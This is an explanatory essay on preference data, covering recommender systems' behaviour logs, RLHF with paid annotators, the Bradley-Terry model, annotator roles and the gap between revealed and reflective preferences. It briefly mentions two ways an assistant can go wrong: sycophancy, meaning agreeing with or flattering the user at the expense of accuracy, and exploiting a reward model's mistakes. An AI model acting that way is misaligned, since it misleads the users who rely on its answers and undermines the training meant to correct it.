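# Preference Data from Users' Own Behaviour and from Paid Annotators

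## What preference data is and who supplies it

Preference data are records showing that a person chose, liked or rated one item or answer above another. Developers use them to train systems to give people what they want, and to test whether those systems do. Recommenders, which pick films, songs or posts for each user, learn mostly from what their users do. Chat assistants have learned mostly from paid annotators, who compared alternative answers to requests that were seldom their own.

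A woman looking for a film to watch in the evening opens a streaming service, which lists titles in an order that depends on what she has played before. She starts a thriller, and the service records whether she finishes it or gives up after ten minutes. She is the end user, the person who asks for something and will use what comes back. Another evening she asks a chat assistant for a film, and it writes her a suggestion. How it answers depends a good deal on the work of an annotator, a person paid to judge outputs for a developer. Months earlier, this contractor read two written suggestions for somebody's film request and marked one as better, without watching either film.

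### How a recommender predicts one person's choices

Netflix says on a help page that its recommendations use signals such as which titles a member starts, whether she finishes them and how she rates them. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, because she gives it on purpose. Starting and finishing a title are implicit feedback, because the service infers a preference from her behaviour. Netflix refers in one place to the likelihood that a member will "enjoy" a title and in another to what she is "most likely to watch". These differ because the log records what she watched, while her enjoyment has to be guessed from it. A preference inferred from a choice is called a revealed preference.

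Her own record is too short to predict much, so the system relies on other people's. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain the simplest method with a viewer called Joe, who likes three films. The system finds three other users who liked those films and looks at what else they liked. All three liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so it comes first in Joe's recommendations, followed by *Dune*, which two of them liked. The method requires no information about the films' content.

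A more powerful method, matrix factorisation, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, in which almost every cell is empty. For implicit feedback, *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) defines the task as ranking, for each user, the items they have not yet interacted with. The system gives every film and every user a list of numbers of the same length, typically 20 to 100 according to Koren and colleagues. To predict how much a user will like a film, it multiplies each number in the user's list by the corresponding number in the film's list and adds up the results.

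Suppose each list has only two numbers, which happen to track seriousness and action, and the woman's are 2 and 1. A film at 0.8 and −0.5 scores (2 × 0.8) + (1 × −0.5) = 1.1 for her. A film at −0.6 and 0.9 scores (2 × −0.6) + (1 × 0.9) = −0.3, so it appears further down her page. The system learns these numbers by predicting a rating it already has, measuring the error, and adjusting both lists slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over all the known ratings, with a penalty on large numbers so that the lists don't just reproduce the few ratings it has. The woman's numbers are therefore based on her own records and the films' on everybody's.

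Some variation in ratings has nothing to do with taste for a particular film, and the system accounts for it separately. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, Koren and colleagues start with a prediction of 3.9 stars for Joe's rating of *Titanic*, before considering his tastes. Behaviour logs need further weighting and correction, because playing something is a much vaguer signal of preference than a star rating. More advanced systems usually replace the multiplication with deep learning, as *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes, but they too start from users' past interactions.

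### How RLHF trains an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a second model that developers train on preference data to predict which answer people would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The basic procedure still applies, though models have changed greatly since then.

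1. OpenAI gathered prompts, mostly from customers trying out its models on a web page, plus some that annotators wrote. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts from a set of roughly 13,000, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For a set of 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt they saw. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
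3. OpenAI trained the reward model on those pairs. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The assistant then answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying from the earlier version of the assistant limited how far it could go in exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

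InstructGPT responded badly to the instruction "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France". An annotator comparing two such lists can check the dates and settings, but not whether the person who asked would enjoy any of the films. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer what the user meant and to skip a prompt if that was very unclear, and they concede that an annotator who sees only the prompt may misread the user's intention.

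Some developers leave out the separate reward model. The best-known alternative is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the assistant on the comparisons themselves and makes the same assumptions about preferences, as Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) explain in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. Many teams also use comparisons made by AI models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that it is not public how many of the comparisons behind the latest assistants still come from people.

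Preference data is collected as comparisons, even though a mark out of ten would carry more information, partly because people can recognise the better of two answers before they are able to write it themselves, and partly because marks drift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The study kept only pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%, and it also rose among votes by the same person. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change. The vote log contains no prompt text, so the study could control for harder questions only through tags and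 similar measures. Still, voters' standard for calling an answer bad evidently changed over those months, while their judgements of which model was better stayed stable.

The drawback of a comparison is that it is only relative. As Lambert points out, a wrong answer may be chosen because the other one was worse.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

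P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives the suggestion of a thriller a score of 2 and the suggestion of a comedy a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. If the scores are right, the thriller should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives about 88.

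In training, the developer already has the annotators' choices and uses the formula to find scores that would have made those choices likely. If the annotator picks the thriller, which already had the higher score, training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If he picks the comedy, training pushes the scores the other way, about 2.7 times as strongly (0.73 against 0.27), because the model had given that choice a low probability. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the pushes roughly cancel. Chatbot Arena has used the same formula for its leaderboard, but with one score for each model, whereas a reward model gives one to each answer.

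The formula assumes that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A beats C 88% of the time, whatever people would say if they compared A and C directly. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert objects that real preferences shift with framing, drift over time and are sometimes circular, and that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste to one number. Some interfaces also let annotators rate how much better an answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

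### One estimate per person, or one score for everybody

The formula has no term for the person judging. A recommender usually keeps separate estimates for each user, such as the woman's 2 and 1 above, so it can rank the same films in opposite orders for two people. A standard reward model gives each answer to a given prompt one score, no matter who asked.

Li and colleagues prove that, for any pair of answers in the training data, the fitted preference equals the share of judges who chose each. They call this majority voting. If 70 of 100 judges prefer a brief reply suggesting a film and 30 prefer a long one, the reward model scores the brief one 0.85 points higher, and training then pushes the assistant towards brief replies for all 100. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who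 wants a formal reply and another who wants a casual one. The two replies get nearly equal scores, and neither user gets what they asked for. Pooling judges' choices does little harm for factual accuracy, where most people want the same thing. A user can state their tastes in the prompt, which the reward model takes as input, but the model has no record of their past choices.

Researchers have built exceptions that closely resemble recommenders. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a reward model that learns a common set of features from many people, then fits a new person's weights on them from a few dozen ranked pairs. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a similar design predicted people's choices better than a single shared reward model did, even with fewer than ten answers from each new user. A separate reward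 model trained from scratch for each person did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to catch up. Joe's recommender uses his neighbours' data to avoid the same problem.

### Three differences inside one contrast

The woman's viewing log differs from the contractor's judgment in three ways, any of which could make the two kinds of data disagree.

One difference between the two sources is whose preference they record. A user picking a film makes a first-person judgement about what she wants for herself, while a paid annotator makes a third-person judgement about what someone else would want or what a written standard requires.

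Another difference is whether the judge shows the preference by acting or states it when asked. If she watches the thriller and then gives it two stars, she provides both kinds of evidence in the same evening, first by watching and then by rating.

Judges also differ in whether they live with the result. The viewer has spent two hours on the film. An annotator who says which of two films he would rather see tonight is also judging by his own taste, but he bears no consequences if he is wrong. The three can combine in other ways. For example, someone who picks a film for her father and watches it with him acts on another person's taste and bears the consequences.

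| Case | Whose preference? | Action or statement? | Does the judge live with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing log | The viewer's own | Action | Yes |
| Thumbs-up in a chatbot | The end user's own | Statement about one answer | Usually |
| User's choice between two answers in a chatbot | The end user's own | Statement comparing two answers | Usually |
| Vote on a public model-comparison site | The visitor's own | Statement comparing two answers | Sometimes |
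| Annotator judging a conversation he or she wrote | Partly the annotator's own, partly the developer's standard | Statement | Barely |
| Annotator judging a stranger's conversation | The stranger's, as the annotator guesses it, or the developer's standard | Statement | No |

Only the viewing log records an action rather than a statement. A study that compares viewing logs with annotators' verdicts on strangers' conversations therefore changes every factor at once, and any gap between them has at least three possible causes. Comparing users' and annotators' choices on the same pairs of answers is easier to interpret because both are statements. None of the columns shows whether a judgement matches the person's reflective preference, which is what she would want after informed and unhurried thought.

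The table's middle rows are less clear-cut than they look. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site of the same name where visitors type any prompt they like, read two answers and vote before they learn which models wrote them. Some visitors have a real question and a stake in the answer, but others only want to see which model gets a riddle wrong, and a vote doesn't show which kind of visitor cast it. When a chatbot shows its own users two answers side by side, the answers can be so alike that the choice is mostly noise, as Lambert says of a pair that ChatGPT once showed him. Companies also differ in whether they train on such choices or only use them to compare models.

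An annotator who judges their own conversation is somewhere between a user and a contractor. In the interface Anthropic used for its early assistants, annotators talked with the model and picked between two replies. In such collection, the conversation normally continues from the chosen reply, so a poor choice makes the annotator's next turn awkward. Unlike a user, though, the annotator made up the request for the job and will never need the answer.

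The number of people who supply a dataset also varies widely. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's published dataset, about 2,370 each. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 243,329 conversations from about 90,000 people, fewer than three each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put Chatbot Arena's total at more than three million votes a little over a year later. Lambert reports, though, that professional workforces still produce the preference datasets for the most popular assistants.

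He also asks, crediting the question to the AI researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. A writer may favour replies that agree with him, and so teach the model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Having someone else judge might avoid that, but it would make long conversations hard to collect, because the writer would have to wait for the judge to choose each reply before continuing.

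## Deciding whose preference the data should represent

A developer has to decide what the judgements should represent before choosing who makes them. The same data can be good evidence for one target and poor evidence for another, and collecting more of it doesn't fix the mismatch.

### Four possible targets

Suppose a man opens a video app in bed at half past ten, meaning to stop at eleven. He is still swiping at one in the morning, and over breakfast he wishes he had gone to sleep. A developer that has his records could pursue any of four aims.

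The easiest preference to infer is his immediate choice of which video to play next when he is in bed with the app open. His viewing log is close to ideal evidence for this, since tomorrow night will probably look much like tonight.

The developer could instead have the data represent how satisfied the user is afterwards. He may have enjoyed a cookery video and resented a ten-minute prank video, even though the log shows that he finished both. If he rates them, his ratings can capture that difference. They don't show whether he wanted to be awake, because he can give a video five stars at 12:50 a.m. and still regret staying up.

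His reflective preference covers the whole night, including the habit. Perhaps he would like twenty minutes of videos and then sleep. Evidence of this preference might be a limit he sets at midday, or his answer to a question the next day. His regret at breakfast is only weak evidence, because a tired man who is late for work isn't thinking calmly either.

The last possible target is a standard that the developer or the public sets, such as a ban on promoting crash diets to teenagers. The standard applies regardless of what the user wants to watch, so the useful labels come from people who can judge whether a video breaks it. The user's own viewing log is nearly useless for that purpose.

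The targets agree on many choices. If he skips football for cookery at 10.35, his later regret is no reason not to show him cookery first. The targets differ on how long he stays and what keeps him there, and training a system on minutes watched rewards it for influencing both.

### Three roles for annotators

A similar question is why anyone should act on paid annotators' verdicts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that developers rarely answer it explicitly, and distinguishes three roles an annotator might have.

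In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The designers can overrule any verdict they dislike, because the annotators are meant to copy the designers' judgement. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", meaning the preferences of the researchers and, through them, OpenAI.

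Annotators can also supply evidence about things designers don't already know. These may be facts, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether most people find a word offensive. Coyne's example is Anthropic's early work on assistants, in which researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

When annotators are treated as an authority, their verdicts count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer reason to act even where it disagrees. A lone contractor has no such authority, but he argues that a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to defer to it. One of his examples is jury learning, a method that lets a developer specify which groups' labels decide a verdict and in what proportions.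 The example is imperfect because a developer that picks the jury keeps much of the power.

Each role leads Coyne to different advice on recruitment, instructions and disagreement:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As error, which the designers' own labels can correct |
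| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually as error, so a majority verdict may do |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the finding, so keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | As a conflict to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

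Suppose 40 out of 100 annotators call a joke offensive. If the annotators are standing in for the designers, the designers can decide whether the joke is offensive and perhaps retrain the annotators who got it wrong. If the annotators are a sample of the community, 40% of them object, and recording the joke as "not offensive" loses that information. If the annotators have the authority to decide, the majority view may prevail, but the developer should then explain to the other 40 why majority rule is fair to them.

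Coyne mainly objects to pipelines that mix roles. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its designers can't then present the remaining verdicts as the public's. He calls this misattribution, and warns that it can make the company seem less responsible for harm even though it has kept control. Vague instructions are also a problem, because an annotator told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or his own idea of those words.

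He allows one exception that bears directly on chat assistants. If designers want whatever some other standard requires, then copying the designers means following that standard. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to infer what the user meant, so InstructGPT arguably falls under this exception. If so, the team should have recruited annotators more for their skill at inferring what users mean than for their agreement with researchers.

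Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role for each kind of judgement and running separate pipelines. When annotators check a dose, they should provide evidence about a fact. An assistant's tone is largely for the company to decide, while a representative group should decide whether the assistant takes a stance on a political controversy. Separate pipelines cost more, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh the resulting scores against each other.

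His roles fit less well when the data should represent one particular user. A representative panel can estimate that 60% of people like short videos, but that doesn't show whether the man in bed likes them. An annotator who guesses what he wants gives indirect evidence. Lambert lists two open questions that affect how good that evidence is: whether labels made at work carry over to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

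### Users' behaviour in the same roles

Coyne's question about annotation also applies when a man swipes to another video at one in the morning. If the swipe is evidence of what he wants, a developer may weigh it against other evidence and discount it if he later says he regretted the night. If he has authority over what he watches, the developer can't set his choice aside merely because it thinks he would be better off asleep.

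The user has a stronger claim to authority than any annotator because he is choosing how to spend his own evening, and he doesn't have to represent anyone else. But that claim covers only his own feed, and recommenders pool their data, so his swipes also affect what strangers see. The heaviest users supply the most records, so the pooled log is a poor basis for deciding what everyone should see. Coyne also suggests that questions put to annotators with authority should make clear how the developer will use the answers, but users who swipe aren't answering a question about how the app should work. A user who sets a nightly limit of thirty minutes comes much closer to answering one.

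Data from users' behaviour still reflects the designers' preferences, because the developer decides which behaviour to count. Somebody chose to count minutes watched rather than, say, the share of users who keep to their limits. A company that describes the result simply as what users want comes close to Coyne's misattribution.

One person's choices can also conflict. The man set a limit at noon and ignored it at midnight. Averaging the two choices makes sense if both are noisy measurements of a single preference. If he has two conflicting preferences, the developer needs a reason to give one more weight.

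### What a person would want on reflection

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave one account of inner conflict, whose terms Sider sets out in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one you act on. The man wants to watch another video but also wants not to act on that desire.

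Frankfurt's own example is an unwilling addict. According to notes from Pomona College, the addict's will is not free because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires wins. The contrast is useful for reading a viewing log, because two people may both watch until one in the morning when only one of them minds.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, while the economist John Harsanyi was writing about welfare. Harsanyi described a person's true preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A developer would need something close to this, but such preferences are hypothetical, so no log can contain them. People also have preferences about their preferences, and Lambert notes that another economist, Albert Hirschman,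 concluded from this that preferences might be impossible to measure.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, are more hopeful. They separate revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely:

- the person accepts a default without actively choosing
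- the choice is complicated
- he has little experience of the results
- someone is marketing to him
- the costs and benefits arrive at different times

An app that plays the next video automatically meets the first condition, and a habit that costs tomorrow's sleep meets the last.

In their example of the timing problem, an action is worth −4 when it is taken and 6 one period later, to a person who counts everything after the present moment at half its value. Suppose the action is putting the phone down at eleven and the later benefit is a rested morning. At noon both lie in the future, so stopping is worth −2 + 3 = 1, and he plans to stop. At eleven the −4 is immediate, so stopping is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and he keeps using the phone. He hasn't learned anything new in between, but his two choices reveal contradictory preferences.

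Beshears and colleagues offer six partial ways of finding the normative preference, several of which a video app could try. It could make users choose a limit, with no default. It could give extra weight to the settings of experienced users, since people may choose better with experience. Credit-card holders, for example, pay a quarter as much in fees after some years as they do when new. But this method suits stable surroundings, and a feed keeps changing as it adapts to its user. The app could also look at what well-informed users choose, or at what users in general choose. Looking at users in general helps if their mistakes roughly cancel out, but it hides differences between users. An analyst could also fit a model of users' mistakes and correct for them, though the model might be wrong.

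Or it could ask him. Economists have tended to distrust such answers because people lose nothing by giving inaccurate ones, and Beshears and colleagues describe a company where this distrust had some basis. Two-thirds of the employees surveyed thought they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues still think it would be strange to infer what someone wants without considering his own view. On their approach, the employees' failure to save more doesn't prove that they were content with their savings, just as breaking his limit doesn't prove that the man likes staying up.

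### A model in which more use brings less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a platform ignores this conflict. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in the model aims to benefit its users but can observe only how much they use it.

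In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences are treated as the person's real ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". If system 1 wants another, the user carries on automatically; otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, there is also a probability q that system 2 still has something to gain from the session. While it does, an item is worth v to it on average. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing, such as sleeping.

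A session therefore has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then it is ready to leave, but it has to wait until system 1 lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average at a loss of W each. Adding the phases gives

average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

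| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

Making the content interesting for longer and making it more moreish both lengthen the average session from five items to eight, but the first raises the user's benefit to 8 and the second lowers it to 2. An A/B test that compared average session length would rate the two changes as equally good. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish (raising p), sessions keep lengthening to about ten items, where the user gains nothing. Slightly beyond that point he quits altogether, and the platform has no warning because it has seen only rising engagement.

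Moreish content is not always bad for people, since a video that appeals to impulse may also be worth watching. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 when p reaches 0.55, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions average 14.5 items. More engagement is therefore a good sign only up to some point, after which it becomes a bad one, and that point can't be found from session length alone.

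In this model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence than a long session. It is still weak evidence, because a user comes back whether the benefit is 2 or 8.

The result is theoretical and involves no measurements of an actual platform; experiments that try to measure the gap between choice and reflection come later. The model also assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them. The man who expects to stop at eleven every night and never does probably can't. He might keep opening the app even though it leaves him worse off, which the model rules out, and then even his return visits would be a misleading sign of its value to him.

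### The case against "true" preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject that kind of assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, where they criticise attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen without lapses of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. They argue that such attempts picture a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no support for that agent's existence. Reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mostly to assist it, so there is no obvious reason why it should have a complete set of preferences of its own.

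Inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice was the mistake. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The data don't show which figure is right, even though the difference looks irrational. In another, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The man's limit at noon and his swipe at midnight conflict in much the same way, so the conflict alone doesn't show that the swipe was the mistake.

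Removing all of a person's reasoning errors might not uncover an underlying preference. Infante and colleagues imagine a diner called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then give him unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. If the pleasure of the cake and the healthiness of the fruit still don't settle which is better for him, he can take whichever is in front without making a reasoning error.

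The preferences people reach through reflection may also depend on how they reflect. The statistician Leonard Savage found that some of his choices between gambles broke the rules of rational choice he had proposed. He redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, felt surer of his preferences in that version, and reversed one of the choices. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think that his train of thought led to the one correct answer.

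*The econ within or the econ above* offers a possible way to avoid the doubtful psychology of the inner agent. It defines purified preferences by consistency among a person's attitudes, whatever mental process produced them. But this doesn't obviously help a developer decide what to do about the man in bed, who could become consistent either by going to sleep or by no longer minding.

The objection is strongest where people have no settled view, as with Joe and the cake. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two competing systems is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Someone who sets a viewing limit every day and breaks it every night is much more like that drug user than like Joe. But if he just watches more on some nights than others, the comparison doesn't hold, and a developer that "corrected" his feed would be inventing a preference for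 him.

This creates a risk of paternalism, since a company could present its own idea of a good evening as what users really want. Beshears and colleagues share the worry. They would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if forced to pick one, and they would have governments offer advice only when several measures of normative preference agree and people remain free to ignore it. A developer could reasonably hold itself to the same test. Infante and colleagues also suggest describing the work more modestly. A professional who has to act on a client's inconsistent answers may tidy them into something usable, provided she doesn't claim to have discovered what the client truly wanted.

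### Why no training signal is neutral

The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that the developer has to take some side. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler first made this argument about a cafeteria, as Infante and colleagues report. If customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, the director influences them however she arranges the food, so she can't just give them what they would have chosen anyway. A feed also has to put something first. The developer can favour what the man wanted at one in the morning, by training on minutes watched, or his judgement the next day, by training on his answers.

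Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in built purely to help the user would have to favour content that raises engagement if it could observe only engagement.

The reply shows that ranking by clicks is a choice that needs defending, but it doesn't establish that reflective preferences exist or that a developer can find them, though its defenders sometimes want it to. If people's reflective answers shift with the framing as much as their choices do, the developer has no stable standard to follow. Infante and colleagues identify this weakness in Sunstein and Thaler's own argument.

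Sugden would rather start from the choices open to people than from a theory of their preferences. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, based on agreement between individuals. For a video app, that would presumably mean giving the man good controls and respecting how he uses them. But the controls need default settings, and many people never change them. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that stopped asking employees to opt in to their retirement plans and began enrolling them automatically. Six months after hiring, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined under the old rule, and between 86% and 96% under the new one, although employees could choose freely under both. A developer that adds an optional bedtime limit still has to decide whether it is on by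 default.

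## Turning clicks and viewing into preference data

A developer that relies on its users' own choices has to turn a log of their behaviour into preference data. When somebody opens a recipe site and taps the third dish on the page, the site can store the account, the time, the dishes it displayed and their order, the tap, and how long the recipe stayed open. The developer then has to decide which of these events count in a dish's favour and by how much, correct for the circumstances that produced them, and train a model on the result. Each step involves a guess about why people acted as they did, and different guesses can lead to opposite rankings of the same two dishes.

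### Why an unwatched programme isn't a disliked one

A viewing log contains only what people watched, so it has no direct record of dislike, such as a one-star rating from an unhappy viewer. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, had this problem when building a recommender for a digital television service that couldn't ask its viewers for ratings. They had four weeks of channel changes from about 300,000 set-top boxes. About 17,000 different programmes aired in that time, and the average box played some part of roughly 107 of them.

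That leaves nearly 16,900 programmes that a typical household didn't watch, and it can't have disliked them all. The household may never have heard of a programme, everyone may have been at work when it aired, or a favourite may have been on another channel at the same time.

When Hu and colleagues inferred preferences from a viewing log, they kept the unwatched programmes in the data but treated each one as very weak evidence of dislike. Systems that learn from star ratings usually ignore the films a user hasn't rated, but doing the same with a viewing log would leave only positive entries, which a model could fit perfectly by predicting that everybody likes everything. Counting every unwatched programme as a firm dislike would be just as bad, because the programmes worth recommending are among them.

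### Separating preference from confidence

Their method starts from r, the number of times a household watched a programme. Watching 70% of it once gives r = 0.7, and watching it all twice gives r = 2. From this they derive two numbers. The preference p is 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 if it watched none. The confidence c measures how far to trust that preference:

c = 1 + αr

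The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows with use, and Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40.

| Viewing | r | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A tenth of the programme | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| All of it, once | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| All of it, three times | 3 | 1 | 121 |

Preference (p) and confidence (c) are separate numbers because people don't necessarily watch most what they like best. Someone may love a film and see it once, yet watch a series she only quite likes every week. Repeated viewing makes it less likely that the first time was an accident, so it raises c but doesn't change p.

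The model itself is matrix factorisation again, with a list of numbers x_u for each household u, a list y_i for each programme i, and x_u · y_i as the prediction. Training looks for the lists that minimise

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ(Σ‖x_u‖² + Σ‖y_i‖²)

The first sum covers every pairing of a household with a programme, including all the zeros, and multiplies each squared prediction error by the confidence for that pairing. The second part is the usual penalty on large parameter values, and Hu and colleagues chose its strength λ by testing on held-out data.

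If the model predicts 0.6 both for a series a household has watched three times and for a documentary it has never watched, the series adds 121 × (1 − 0.6)² = 19.4 to the total, while the documentary adds 1 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. Training therefore puts much more weight on raising the prediction for the series than on lowering the one for the documentary. If similar households enjoyed the documentary, its prediction can stay high despite the zero, and the system can recommend it.

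With 300,000 households and 17,000 programmes, the first sum has about five billion terms. Hu and colleagues made it manageable by holding the programmes' numbers fixed and using an exact formula to find the best numbers for each household, then holding the households' numbers fixed and doing the same for each programme. About ten rounds are usually enough. Unwatched programmes all have a confidence of 1, so the system can calculate their combined contribution and then adjust only for the hundred or so programmes each household watched.

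Some values of r ran into the hundreds because a recorder had taped the same programme for hours every day. For the television data, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced αr with α log(1 + r/ε), where ε is 10⁻⁸. With this change, a hundred viewings carry about 1.25 times the confidence of one viewing, rather than about 98 times as under the simple formula.

To test the method, they ranked all the programmes for each household and then checked which ones the household watched the following week. They left out programmes it had watched less than half of and programmes it had already seen, because repeats are easy to predict. The score is how far down the ranking the watched programmes came on average, so lower is better and a random order would score 50%. Each of the three factor models in the table used lists of 100 numbers.

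| Method | Average position in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first, for everyone | 16.46% |
| Factor model that treats r itself as the preference | 13.40% |
| Programmes similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Factor model using p without confidence | 10.49% |
| Factor model using p and c | 8.56% |

Replacing the amount of viewing with a yes or no improved the predictions, and using the amount as a measure of confidence in that yes or no improved them again. The test can't show that viewers enjoyed the programmes, though. Hu and colleagues also point out that a recommender should help people find things they wouldn't otherwise have found, so predicting what they would watch anyway is only an indirect test of its recommendations. The service had no way to track how viewers reacted to those recommendations.

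Giving every zero the same confidence was also a convenience. Hu and colleagues suggest that a zero might deserve less confidence if the unwatched programme was on an obscure channel or clashed with a favourite. A website that logs what it displays can go further and distinguish items the user passed over from items it never showed her.

### Reading clicks as comparisons

Someone who clicks the third result on a search page has probably read the second and decided against it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, turn this into a rule that treats a clicked result as preferred to every result above it that the searcher skipped.

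If a user clicks results 1, 3 and 5, the rule yields three preferences: result 3 over result 2, and result 5 over results 2 and 4. It yields no preference about result 6, since the user may never have looked at it. It also doesn't rank the clicked results against one another.

Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer set questions. The students read mostly from top to bottom, and they were much more likely to have looked at results above the one they clicked than at those below. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They still favoured the first result when the researchers swapped the two without telling them, which suggests that people trust a search engine's order. When the researchers reversed the whole first page, the results students clicked were less relevant than usual. A click therefore depends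 on the result's position and the results around it, as well as on the result itself, so it is hard to interpret as a judgment that the result is good.

The comparisons were more reliable. They matched judges' relevance rankings about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges agreed with one another roughly 80% to 90% of the time, so a skipped result followed by a click was nearly as informative as a second judge. But the researchers had set the questions, and most had a findable answer. The agreement shows that clicks can reveal which result looks more relevant, though people can agree on that more easily than on which film somebody would enjoy tonight.

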